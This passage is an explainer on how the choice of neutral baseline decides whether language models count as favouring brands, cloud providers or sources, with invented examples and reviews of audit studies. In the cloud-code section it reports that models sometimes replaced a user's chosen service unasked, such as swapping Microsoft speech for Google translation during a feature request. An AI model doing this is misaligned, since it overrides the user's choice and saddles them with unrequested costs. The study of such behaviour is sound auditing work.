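# Choosing a neutral baseline for judging product or source favouritism in language model answers

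## How the choice of baseline decides whether a model counts as biased

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to questions. People ask chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which running shoes to buy, which insurer to choose or where to read about an illness. The answer usually names only a handful of products or sources. If a model keeps naming the same few, the makers of the products it leaves out may call it biased, and so may a buyer who has come to distrust its advice.

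Whether a model counts as biased depends on the baseline, which is the standard against which an auditor compares its recommendations. Favouritism is a repeated departure from a stated baseline to the advantage of one product, brand or source. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) traced much of the confusion about biased algorithms to the word "bias", which some people use as a neutral description and others as a reproach. They define bias as "deviation from a standard" and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. Their example is employment in the United States, where women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions depart from the make-up of the population, but judging whether either gap is wrong takes a moral standard as well as facts about how the gap arose.

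### From answers to shares

An audit of recommendations uses thousands of conversations rather than one. For example, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, took phrases that people type into search engines, kept the commercial ones that name no brand, and had a language model turn each into a question, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They put 80 questions to three AI search systems ten times each, with web search on and off, and with and without a short description of the buyer, which produced 19,200 answers. A separate model listed the brands in every answer, and the researchers merged variant spellings by hand. They checked 30 answers themselves and found that 96% of the extracted names were correct.

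The list of names yields two measures. The mention rate is the fraction of answers that name a brand at least once. The recommendation share is the brand's fraction of all recommendations across all answers. Suppose 100 answers list three brands each, and one brand appears in 60 of them. Its mention rate is 60%, but its recommendation share is 20%, since it received 60 of the 300 recommendations. Recommendation shares add up to 100% over all brands, whereas the mention rates in this case add up to 300%, so it makes no sense to compare a mention rate directly with a market share.

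The wording of the question also matters. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, in separate conversations, to recommend one and then pick. In 26 categories, the models' most common pick differed from the brand they named most often. For running shoes, they named Nike but picked Brooks when asked for advice. An auditor who only asks models to name a brand may be measuring fame, so testing a complaint about advice requires questions that ask for advice.

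Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) study whether search engines treat groups of providers fairly. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, they break every measure of this fairness into three computations: measuring how much of the ranking each group occupies, defining a target, and comparing the two. The targets they list are equal shares, shares in proportion to each group's items in the collection, and shares in proportion to its relevant items. They let the choice depend on the application. The first and last computations are technical, and most of the disagreement about whether a model is biased comes from the choice of target.

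### Six baselines

Under the uniform baseline, a model should recommend every option equally often, which assumes that the options are interchangeable for the person asking. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to make this assumption true when they studied how models choose among online services that a program can call, for example to fetch a weather forecast. They sorted the services into ten groups of five that do the same job. If any of the five will do, a steady preference for one needs an explanation. Running shoes are a harder case because they differ in ways that matter to runners. The uniform rate also depends on the candidate set, the list of options that the auditor treats as eligible.

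Under the market-share baseline, recommendations should be in proportion to sales, users or audience. Using it as a standard for good answers means assuming that what people have bought is a fair guide to what suits them, which is sometimes true. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) note in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that a product may sell more because it is better or cheaper, but also because its maker advertises heavily. Sales figures mix these causes, and so does any baseline built from them.

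A quality baseline ties recommendations to how good the options are, as judged by tests, experts, ratings or stated attributes. It requires a measure of quality that popularity has not already influenced, and some agreement among buyers about what they want. It also has two versions, which people rarely distinguish. In the proportional version, which *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics (2020)* describes, an item that contributes 10% of the relevance to a request should receive about 10% of the exposure. The best-first version allows only rankings that follow the order of relevance. The two may not differ much for a long list, but when a user wants a single name, the best-first version gives every recommendation to the top product.

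The training-frequency baseline sets each option's expected share of the model's answers equal to its share of mentions in the training text. It predicts the model's behaviour without defining a good answer. An auditor who used it as a standard of merit would have to assume that being mentioned amounts to being recommended, but a product recall can generate as much text as a glowing review.

A name-swap test uses the model's own answers as the baseline. The auditor changes only the brand or source name in a description and checks whether the recommendation changes. Monaco and colleagues call the criterion "equal rank at equal content". Using this baseline means assuming that the name carries no legitimate information beyond the description. That is plausible when the description is complete, but less plausible when a known name indicates a repair network or a record of quality control that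 the description leaves out.

The rival-model baseline, finally, is what other companies' models recommend when asked the same question. It is useful for testing whether a company's model promotes that company's own products. In Parikh's data, Anthropic's models named Anthropic's assistant Claude in 92% of their answers to a request for an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models. The baseline assumes that the rivals have no preference in common, and it cannot detect a preference that all the models share. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because Parikh found that the models shifted together toward recommending the same brands, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that most of the models they tested preferred the same services.

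### Four brands and four verdicts

The table below is an invented example in which four brands make up the whole market. The figures in the first four rows are percentages. The model's recommendations are the same in every column.

| Invented example | Model's recommendation share | Uniform baseline | Market-share baseline (sales) | Training-frequency baseline (mentions) | Quality baseline (expert first choices) |
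|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 40 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Brand B | 30 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Brand C | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Brand D | 10 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Ratio for brand A | | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total variation distance | | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points | 20 points |

The ratio is the recommendation share divided by the baseline share, and 1 means no bias. Brand A receives 1.6 times its equal share, so the model favours it by that baseline. The ratio is 0.8 against sales, which means the model disfavours A. It is 1.0 against the training text, which is neutral, and 2.0 against the experts' first choices, which is favouritism again. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) uses the same ratio in an experiment with ten products, where the fair share is 10%. The ratio there cannot exceed 10, because no product can receive more than 100% of the recommendations.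 The maximum falls to 4 when the fair share is 25%, so ratios from audits with different baselines are hard to compare.

The pattern is different for Brand D, which gets 0.4 times its equal share, twice its share of sales, and exactly the share the experts would give it. The choice of baseline therefore determines which brands appear disadvantaged, as well as by how much.

To describe all four brands with one number, an auditor can use the total variation distance. With *p* for a brand's recommendation share and *b* for its baseline share, the formula is

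TV = ½ × Σ |*p* − *b*|,

where the sum runs over all brands. Against sales the gaps are 10, 0, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 20, and half of that is 10. The halving is there because every misplaced recommendation shows up twice, as one brand's surplus and another's shortfall. A distance of 10 points means that 10 of every 100 recommendations would have to go to a different brand before the model matched the baseline. Zero means a perfect match. Blankenstein and colleagues read their results in this way. They average one distance for the choice of service and one for its position in the list, and six of their seven models score between 0.3 and 0.4, so that roughly 30 to 40% of the selections would have to move.

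The distance doesn't show which products a model favours. The model in the example is 20 points from both the uniform baseline and the experts' quality baseline, but it over-recommends A and B relative to the uniform baseline and only A, at the expense of B and C, relative to the experts'. The distance also depends on how the quality baseline is defined. If B, the experts' favourite, should get every recommendation, the distance rises from 20 points to 70.

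Research on recommender systems, the software behind "customers also bought" lists, has had this ambiguity for years. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on popularity bias and found no single definition. Some papers define it as recommending popular items more than their popularity warrants, others as any strong emphasis on popular items. Brand A, the best seller in the example, has 50% of sales and 40% of recommendations, so the model shows no popularity bias under the first definition but a lot under the second. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems (2024)* takes a third position, that recommending popular items more often is acceptable if they are more relevant to the user. On that view, the auditor can't judge bias from the sales column or the uniform column and needs something like the experts' choices.

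### Other ways to state the gap

The simplest alternative to the ratio is the difference in percentage points. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models (2025)* defines bias as the observed share of an attribute minus its share in an ideal reference distribution, so zero means no bias. Ratios draw more attention to small brands than differences do, so the choice of measure can change which brand appears most affected. With sales as the baseline, brand A is 10 points short and brand D is 5 points over, so A has the larger gap in points, but D stands out more in ratios, at 2.0 compared with 0.8 for A.

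Averaging ratios can also mislead. If one brand is at double its baseline and another is at half, their mean ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the model tends to favour both. Base-2 log ratios avoid this problem because doubling counts as +1, halving as −1 and no bias as 0. However, the log ratio is undefined for a brand that the model never names, because zero has no logarithm.

A regression slope describes how recommendations rise with some property of the brands. Monaco and colleagues relate each brand's mention rate to the logarithm of monthly Google searches for its name. Their slope is the number of extra mentions per 100 answers that goes with a tenfold rise in searches, and zero means that popularity makes no difference. Zero is not the right value under every baseline, however. In the invented example, a straight line fitted to recommendation shares against sales shares has a slope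 of 0.65: each extra point of sales goes with about two thirds of a point more in recommendations. An auditor with the uniform baseline expects a slope of 0 and reports popularity bias. Under the market-share baseline the no-bias value is 1, and the same slope means that the model spreads its recommendations more evenly than buyers spread their money. (The Gini index, a common measure of concentration, has the uniform baseline built in, since its zero point is equal shares.)

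### Why one answer is not enough

All of these measures need shares, which a single answer does not provide. A language model builds a reply piece by piece, normally choosing each piece at random according to the probabilities it computes for all possible next pieces. Running the same question again can therefore produce an answer that begins with a different brand and continues differently. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats a recommendation as a probability distribution that the auditor estimates from repeated runs.

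The brands an AI search engine names can vary widely when the same question is repeated. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put the same questions to four AI search engines up to ten times within a day and compared the brands in each pair of answers. They measured overlap as the number of brands in both answers divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.33 for sporting goods and 0.46 to 0.48 for telecommunications and consumer electronics. Answers from consecutive days overlapped at least as much, so the variation probably comes mostly from randomness in the systems and little from changes on the web.

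In the four-brand example, suppose the auditor had collected only 20 independent recommendations, eight of them for A. The measured share is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares compatible with such a sample, runs from 19% to 64%. All four baselines for A lie inside that interval, so the auditor could not rule out any of the four verdicts. With 200 recommendations and the same share, the interval narrows to between 33% and 47%, and only the training-frequency baseline lies inside it. Small samples also inflate the total variation distance, since chance gaps in either direction count as departures. A model that chose among the four brands with equal probability would, on average, be about 15 points from the uniform baseline after 20 picks and about 1.5 points from it after 2,000.

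Real audits have the same problem. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 queries about running gear to OpenAI's search system and found that 9.5% of the citations went to the Tom's Guide website and 6.0% to the Runner's World website. The confidence intervals (5.5 to 12.5% and 4.0 to 8.0%) overlap, and Sielinski concludes that the sample cannot show which site the system cites more.

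The number of runs needed depends on the questions. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) offers a rule based on a pilot study: the number of runs should be four times the variance among repeated answers to one question, divided by the variance between questions. This follows from requiring that 80% of the variation in the averages reflect real differences between questions. For a set of 250 quite different questions, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27, with an interval from zero to 0.52, and those data can't determine how many runs are needed. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that the reliability estimates behind them came from synthetic data. He is also affiliated with a company that sells a product built on the method, so the rule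 deserves an independent test.

Repeating a question averages out only the random variation between runs. If a model's answer depends on whether the user writes "best" or "good", a thousand runs of one wording will measure the response to that wording precisely but miss the effect of changing it. Auditors therefore need many questions as well as many runs, and separate figures for each model and version.

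### Explaining, predicting and judging

Auditors may compare a model's recommendations with a baseline to find out where a pattern comes from, how it will affect a market, or whether it is wrong.

The training-frequency baseline is the obvious candidate for explaining a model's answers. In the invented example, it lies closest to those answers, 5 points away, which suggests that they largely reflect the training text. This evidence is only suggestive, because well-known brands tend to have high sales, heavy advertising and many mentions all at once. Malthouse and colleagues face the same problem when they relate recommendations to advertising, press coverage and search interest, so they treat the associations as exploratory.

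Parikh examined three open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In one of them, before any training in conversation, a sentence beginning "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" led to Firefox in 13 of 20 continuations, while a sentence about a well-known browser led to Chrome in 10. A plain count of mentions would miss that difference because it ignores context. Later, when the models learned from pairs of answers which one was better, the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous one rose by 11 to 24 points, although in one of the three the shift appeared a stage later in sampled answers. Yet among 260,000 such pairs for one model family, the better answer named the recommended brand in response to a relevant request only three times, so brand counts in the training data do not explain the change. Parikh suspects that the other models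 that had judged the answers caused it, but he could not prove this.

Even if the counts did account for everything, the answers could still be unfair. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision (2024)*, a survey of systems that classify images, describes a measure called bias amplification, which includes only what a model adds to the imbalances in its training data. A model that exactly reproduces the skew in its training data scores zero. This helps an engineer look for the source of a problem, but a neglected producer can't use it to judge whether the skew was deserved.

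Predicting how a model will change sales requires a different baseline, which is what people would have bought without it. Suppose that one buyer in five in the four-brand market begins to follow the model, and that these buyers would otherwise have bought in the same proportions as everyone else. Brand A's sales then fall from 50% to 48%, and D's rise from 5% to 6%. The model favours A under the uniform baseline, which would have wrongly suggested that A's sales would rise. Current sales only approximate what the model's users would have bought, since people who ask a model for advice may differ from those who do not. Klimashevskaia and colleagues report a field test on a North American retailer's site that shows why this comparison matters. The recommender system raised sales of niche products, but it raised sales of popular ones more, and the overall diversity of sales fell. Someone who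 looked only at the niche products would have concluded that diversity had risen.

Judging a model's recommendations requires a claim about how they should be distributed. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity (2020)* discusses a distinction, due to Mitchell and colleagues, between the world as it is and the world "as it should and could be". Sales figures describe the world as it is. An auditor who judges bias against them assumes that the market leader deserves its lead, including any part of it that came from advertising or a head start. Equal shares are a fair standard when a model chooses among interchangeable weather services, but a poor one when products differ in quality. In the invented market, the experts' choices are a better basis for claiming that A gets more than it deserves, provided that the experts are independent of A and weighed what buyers care about. Those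 choices don't show where A's surplus came from, and they would mislead a forecaster, because A loses sales as more buyers follow the model even though it receives double its expert share.

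## Cloud services in generated code: equal shares against market shares

Programmers ask language models to write code that stores files, sends e-mail or turns speech into text. Such code often relies on another company's service, and many of these services come from cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A model that writes the code therefore often chooses the provider too, and a programmer who doesn't read the code closely may pay a company they never picked.

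*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the subject, describes how one of its researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a bug in a voice-control program for smart homes. The program was built on Dragonfly, an open-source framework. Gemini rewrote it around Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 Turbo added the missing lines and changed nothing else.

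### How the study identified providers

The researchers collected 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, payment processing and cloud hosting, and divided them into 145 specific requirements. For each scenario they listed at least five services from different providers. Combining the requirements with six kinds of coding task gave them 17,014 prompts. In one task, generation, the model writes a new program from a description. In the other five, the prompt contains a program that already uses a particular service, and the model has to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove code that does nothing.

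The researchers tested 2024 versions of seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V2.5. They ran each generation prompt 20 times and every other prompt five times. Of the 610,715 responses, 591,083 contained usable code. Only 20,026 of those came from the generation task, so the evidence on which providers the models choose freely rests on a small fraction of the total. A typical scenario has about five generation prompts.

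The libraries that code loads and the web addresses it contacts usually identify its cloud provider. The researchers matched these features automatically and asked GPT-4o to name the provider when nothing matched. Two of them then checked 10,000 labels by hand, spending about 70 hours each, and reported no errors.

### What the Gini index treats as fair

To measure how unevenly a model spreads its choices, Zhang and colleagues use the Gini index, which is best known from statistics on income inequality. The formula is

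G = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* × Σ *x*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of providers and *x*ᵢ is how often the model used provider *i*, with the providers in order from least to most used. The factor in brackets is negative for the little-used providers and positive for the heavily used ones. If the model uses all of them equally, the terms cancel and G is 0, the "no bias" value. If one provider gets everything, G is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 as the number of providers grows.

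The median across models and scenarios was 0.80. Model averages ranged from 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek-V2.5 reached 0.94 in speech recognition because 98.6% of its programs used Google.

These values look high, but a model can get a high score by copying an unequal market. Take an invented market in which four providers have 60, 25, 10 and 5% of sales, and a model that uses them in exactly those proportions. In ascending order the shares are 5, 10, 25 and 60, and the factors are −3, −1, 1 and 3. So

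G = (−15 − 10 + 25 + 180) / (4 × 100) = 0.45.

The model has added nothing to the inequality of the market, and an auditor with a uniform baseline still finds it biased.

G also depends on which providers are counted. Suppose the same market has six more providers with almost no sales, and the model never uses them. Its answers stay the same, but *n* rises to 10 and G to 0.78, close to the median in the study. Zhang and colleagues set *n* to the number of providers that appeared in the models' responses for a scenario. This excludes any provider that no model used, but an obscure provider that one model used once still counts and raises the other models' scores.

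The index also does not reflect which provider is used most. For e-mail marketing, GPT-4o scored 0.85, largely because 80.4% of its programs used SMTP, the open standard for sending mail. No company owns SMTP, so this high score is poor evidence that the model favours a particular company.

### Amazon and Azure

Zhang and colleagues also compare the models' choices with market shares, which is more informative than the index. They cite a 2024 report by Hava that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft Azure 23%. In the programs the seven models wrote for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was just over 30% and Azure's was 2%. The table below compares these shares with both baselines. The uniform baseline assumes five eligible providers because each scenario had at least five services.

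| | Share of hosting code | Equal share (five providers) | Ratio to equal share | Market share | Ratio to market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 32% | 0.94 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 23% | 0.09 |

Amazon goes from clearly favoured to roughly neutral when the baseline changes from equal shares to market shares. Azure is far below both baselines. Its 2% would be an equal share only if 50 providers were eligible, so changing the number of eligible providers is unlikely to make the models look neutral towards it. Amazon's result under equal shares depends more on that number, since with only three eligible providers its 30% would be slightly less than an equal share.

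A small rival that complains about Amazon's lead therefore has a case only if it can defend equal shares as the baseline, whereas Microsoft has a case under either baseline. Amazon also wasn't the main beneficiary of Azure's absence. Amazon and Microsoft together have 55% of the market but only about 32% of the code. Up to 68% of the programs used something else, while other providers have 45% of the market.

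Azure's result is unlikely to be due to chance. The hosting figures come from roughly 700 answers, and a provider with a true share of 23% would very rarely appear in only 14 of them. But those answers come from repeating about five prompts, so a quirk in a few descriptions could have affected the result. This is less of a concern because the pattern extends beyond hosting. In the 15 scenarios that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve, Microsoft accounted for less than 8% of the code from any model. Most models favoured Amazon, though Llama and Google's Gemini favoured Google. Across all 30 scenarios, Google was the most frequent favourite, but it had an advantage because it offers services for 28 of them, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft.

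The result applies to code and may not carry over to advice. When the researchers asked the models to rank the providers, the rankings agreed significantly with the models' coding choices in only 8.1% of cases. Microsoft did badly in the rankings too, as only Claude 3.5 Sonnet put it ahead of Amazon and Google, and in just one scenario.

### Newer models

All seven models are now old. The closest academic follow-up is *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). It tests 13 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 20 scenarios. It mainly examines whether models favour their own makers, but it also reports the raw shares. Three of the models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, have no known tie to the providers in the test. When asked for single programs, these three used Amazon about 26% of the time on average, Google 28%, and Microsoft and OpenAI combined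 27%. IBM and Alibaba each got less than 1%.

Microsoft's apparent recovery may not be real, because Catal and colleagues count OpenAI's services as Microsoft's, and some of their scenarios require what OpenAI sells, such as access to a hosted language model. The figure therefore can't be used to confirm or refute Azure's 2%.

The neutral result for Amazon is less robust. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study from the company Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 open-ended requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself. They tested it with three models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For deployment (putting a finished program online), the agent chose two specialist hosting companies, Vercel in 86 of 112 usable answers and Railway in 32, sometimes both. It never made a traditional cloud provider its main choice for deployment,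 but Amazon's S3 service came first for file storage, with 32.5%. Amazon's share of the agent's choices was thus close to its market share for storage and zero for deployment. Claude Code also extracted the choices from its own answers, which could introduce some error, though probably not enough to hide a real preference for Amazon in deployment.

Averaging over several models can hide such differences. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same requests to OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3, and to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6. For code that runs close to users, Codex chose Cloudflare Workers 49% of the time and Claude Code 9%. If Cloudflare's market share were halfway between these figures, the two agents' average would look neutral, even though Codex chose Cloudflare more often than its market share and Claude Code less often. The 30% that Zhang and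 colleagues found for Amazon is also an average, taken over seven models.

### Which market share?

Calling Amazon's share neutral assumes that 32% is the right number to compare it with. Cloud market shares usually measure spending, so large customers count for more than small ones. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), for instance, gives Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of enterprise spending in the third quarter of 2025. Suppose one provider has ten customers who each pay $1,000 a month and another has 1,000 customers who each pay $10. Their revenue is equal, but the second has 99% of the customers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a short program is probably more like the second provider's customers.

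The programming language also matters, because the prompts asked for Python and, as Zhang and colleagues concede, Microsoft's customers may work more in other languages, such as C#. Nobody in this literature reports Azure's share among Python programmers. If it were 10% rather than 23%, the ratio would rise from 0.09 to 0.2, still well below 1.

A single figure for the whole cloud market also covers very different purchases, and the storage and deployment results suggest that each task needs its own figure. The cloud market is the wrong market for two of the other scenarios, weather data and payments. Market shares also change over time. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon lost two points in a year and Google gained two. A shift of that size does not change either result in the table, but an auditor comparing closer numbers would have to match the date of the market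 data to the model.

Free software is the hardest case for this baseline. A library that costs nothing has no revenue, so a baseline built on spending gives it an expected share of zero. Code that the model writes itself, without any outside tool, isn't in the market, yet Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code did this in 12% of usable answers.

The generation prompt in the study by Zhang and colleagues asked for code "that uses open-source services". Read literally, this excludes Amazon's and Microsoft's hosting services, which are commercial, so a model that answered with free tools was following the prompt. Read loosely, it could include any service with a freely available library for connecting to it, which would cover all the big providers. The study's own lists mix paid services with free libraries, so it isn't clear which providers were eligible. This weakens any comparison with shares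 of spending. It doesn't explain the gap between Amazon and Azure, however, because both are commercial and the models used one about 15 times as often as the other.

### Should models copy the market?

Zhang and colleagues mention "aligning LLM's preferences with real-world market distributions" as a possible remedy. They worry that Azure will lose customers as models write more code. A model that matched the market would at least not cause that shift by itself. It would still do badly on their index, since a model that copies the invented market of 60, 25, 10 and 5% scores 0.45.

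The usual objection to copying market shares is that it protects the leading companies. How much it protects them depends on how many customers follow the model. Suppose a new provider has 5% of the market, 15% of customers would choose it on their own, and customers choose again each year. Without the model, the newcomer reaches 15% in the first year. If half the customers follow a model that copies last year's shares, it reaches 10% in the first year, 12.5% in the second and 13.75% in the third. If all of them follow the model, it stays at 5%. The model therefore delays a better product, but blocks it only if every customer follows the model.

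Equal shares would give the newcomer 20% of recommendations in a market of five providers, but would give a bad product the same share. Neither baseline accounts for what each user needs. A model that met the market-share baseline by picking providers at random, in proportion to market share, would send 23% of its users to Azure regardless of their needs. A model that chose the best provider for each user would be more helpful, but there is no reason to expect its overall recommendations to match market shares.

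### The service the user had already chosen

The five tasks with existing code avoid these problems because the baseline is the provider the code already uses. If a program uses IBM's translation service and the user asks only for a bug fix, the baseline is IBM. The expected number of replacements is zero unless the user asks for a change or the task requires one. An auditor doesn't need a list of eligible providers, sales figures or an opinion on whether IBM should have more customers. Replacing a market leader with a small rival counts as a departure from the baseline, and so does replacing a small rival with a market leader.

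The models replaced the user's service without being asked in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, an average of 2.00%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it most often, at 3.9%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama did it least, at 1.4%. Most cases came from debugging and translation, where models tend to rewrite a lot. When the task was to add tests or a feature, the rate was 0.3%.

Even at a rate of 2%, a single replacement can create a lot of extra work. In one example, a user with a customer-service program built on Microsoft's speech service asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to add live translation. The model returned code that used Google's translation service and dropped the Microsoft part. Anyone who adopted that code would need a new account, new security settings and perhaps a new contract.

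Zhang and colleagues showed altered programs to 50 people with research or development experience, who judged the response acceptable in 87% of their votes. The researchers conclude that the changes are hard to spot, although some participants may have noticed them and not minded. When they then pointed out the replacement in the Dragonfly case, 66% of participants called it unnecessary and 60% said it undermined their right to choose.

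Whether the replacements also amount to favouritism is less clear. Google was the most common new provider, with 14.9% of cases, and Microsoft the most commonly replaced, with 11.5%. But Google's wider range gives it more chances to appear, and the pattern of new providers did not correlate significantly with the models' preferences in the generation task. Replacement rates for each original provider are easier to interpret. Models replaced Vercel in 16% of its cases but never replaced MongoDB or Twilio, which had more than 4,000 cases each. Much of the 2% could be careless rewriting rather than a preference for particular companies. Either way, the user asked for a bug fix and got a different supplier. A provider that claims favouritism has to show that the replacements lean in one direction.

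Some of the replacements are also defensible. In one case, GPT-4o deleted a call to a Google image-analysis service when told to remove useless code from an image-compression program. The program had used the call to get a score for the image's dominant colour, then used that score as the compression quality. This makes little sense, and a human reviewer might well have cut the call too, but the study counts the deletion as a violation of the user's intent. The "user's choice" was also artificial, because GPT-4o had written the original programs. With real requests, an auditor would have to find out whether the user cared about the service or had merely inherited it.

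The researchers also tried to prevent replacements by changing the instructions. They used a smaller set of prompts, many of which had triggered replacements before, so the starting rate was high, averaging about 30%. Telling the models to keep the named service cut it to about 10%. Telling them to answer "from a fair and objective perspective" raised it to about 44%. The reason is unclear, but perhaps asking for fairness led the models to reconsider all the providers, even though the user only wanted to keep one.

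## American brands and universities: regional parity, sales figures and league tables

A model can also favour a whole country's companies over foreign ones. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recommend American brands, universities and cities more often than European or Asian ones. An auditor making this comparison has to decide how many recommendations each region should get and which part of the world the question is about.

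### How ChoiceEval compares regions

The researchers call their method ChoiceEval. They defined nine types of consumer, such as budget-conscious buyers and people who care about the environment. GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics, which gave 2,070 questions. In March 2025 the researchers put these questions to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They asked in English, from Sweden, and started a new chat for each question. Newer models have since replaced all three.

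GPT-4o also extracted the top five recommendations from each answer, repeating the extraction five times, and the researchers kept the names that came up most often. A human reviewer checked the lists for 15 questions per topic and agreed with all of them. For the eight topics about companies, universities or cities, the researchers then dropped every name that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers and assigned the rest to regions, mostly by where they are headquartered.

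To compare two regions, they use the logarithm of the ratio between their recommendations:

L = ln[(*a* + 0.5) / (*b* + 0.5)],

where *a* is the number of recommendations for American options and *b* the number for European or Asian ones. If a model recommends American brands 60 times and European brands 20 times, L is ln(60.5/20.5), or 1.08. Raising *e* to that power gives a ratio of about 3 to 1. A positive value means more American recommendations, a negative value means fewer, and zero means equal numbers. The added 0.5 keeps the formula defined when one region gets nothing. The researchers calculated L for each type of consumer, averaged the nine values and tested whether the average differed from zero.

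Zero is therefore their "no bias" value, which amounts to a uniform baseline for regions, however many brands each region has.

| Average log ratio | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes, US and Europe | 1.56 | 1.48 | 1.11 |
| Running shoes, US and Asia | 1.91 | 1.98 | 2.21 |
| Universities, US and Europe | 2.46 | 2.15 | 2.58 |
| Universities, US and Asia | 3.74 | 4.96 | 4.94 |
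| Laptops, US and Europe | 4.38 | 4.96 | 4.02 |
| Laptops, US and Asia | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Smartphones, US and Europe | 2.46 | 2.89 | 1.41 |
| Smartphones, US and Asia | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.03 |

All three models recommended more American than foreign running shoes and universities. GPT recommended about 4.4 American shoes for every European one (a score of 1.48). For smartphones, no model favoured American brands over Asian ones. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended the two about equally often, and GPT recommended Asian phones about 1.4 times as often as American ones. Samsung appeared in at least 91% of each model's smartphone answers. Gemini also split its laptop recommendations almost evenly between American and Asian brands.

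These exceptions contradict the statement in the paper's discussion that the ratios for Gemini and GPT approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison. GPT's ratio for running shoes is well below that, and its ratio for smartphones has the opposite sign.

The largest values in the table are also less precise than they look. GPT's 4.96 for universities is what the formula gives for 71 American recommendations and no Asian ones, since ln(71.5/0.5) = 4.96. If the value does come from a zero count, as seems likely, it depends heavily on the added 0.5, and adding 1 instead would lower it to about 4.3. GPT may still have named some Asian universities, because the researchers had already dropped the rarely named ones. Dropping these removes more recommendations from a region with many little-known options than from a region with a few famous ones.

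### Equal regions are not equal firms

Some regions have more companies in a given market than others. Hardly any large laptop makers are European, so a model could reach zero favouritism only by recommending obscure European laptops as often as all the American brands combined, which would benefit no buyer.

Rienecker and colleagues count four American, three European and three Asian companies among the ten largest running shoe brands, which allows a better comparison. A model that recommended all ten equally often would recommend American and European brands in a ratio of 4 to 3, a log ratio of ln(4/3), or 0.29. GPT's log ratio of 1.48 is 1.19 higher, so after adjusting for the number of companies, GPT recommended American shoe brands about 3.3 times as often as European ones, compared with 4.4 times before the adjustment. The adjusted figure is calculated from the published numbers and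 does not appear in the paper.

The adjustment leaves most of the American advantage in place, but a market-share baseline might remove more of it. The p-value reported for GPT's shoe result implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.3. Equal treatment of companies would give a value of 0.29, which is outside that interval. But if American companies sold twice as many running shoes as European ones, the expected value would be 0.69, which is inside it, and the auditor could no longer rule out that GPT was following the market.

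Counting companies has the opposite effect for smartphones, where few American companies compete. Suppose the candidate set has two American and six Asian phone makers. If GPT recommended every company equally often, the log ratio would be ln(2/6), or −1.10. GPT's actual log ratio is −0.36, so American makers would average about twice as many recommendations as Asian ones. A topic can therefore show an American advantage when companies are compared, even if it shows none when regions are compared.

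Sales are another possible baseline. GPT's smartphone recommendations would match the market if American makers had about 41% of the two regions' combined sales. Their share depends partly on whether the auditor counts phones sold or revenue, because iPhones cost more than most phones.

### Do the outside checks fit the questions?

Rienecker and colleagues' main analysis compares regions, but they also check five topics against outside data. They conclude that the models favour American options more than the country's competitive position justifies. Some of the checks support this conclusion much better than others.

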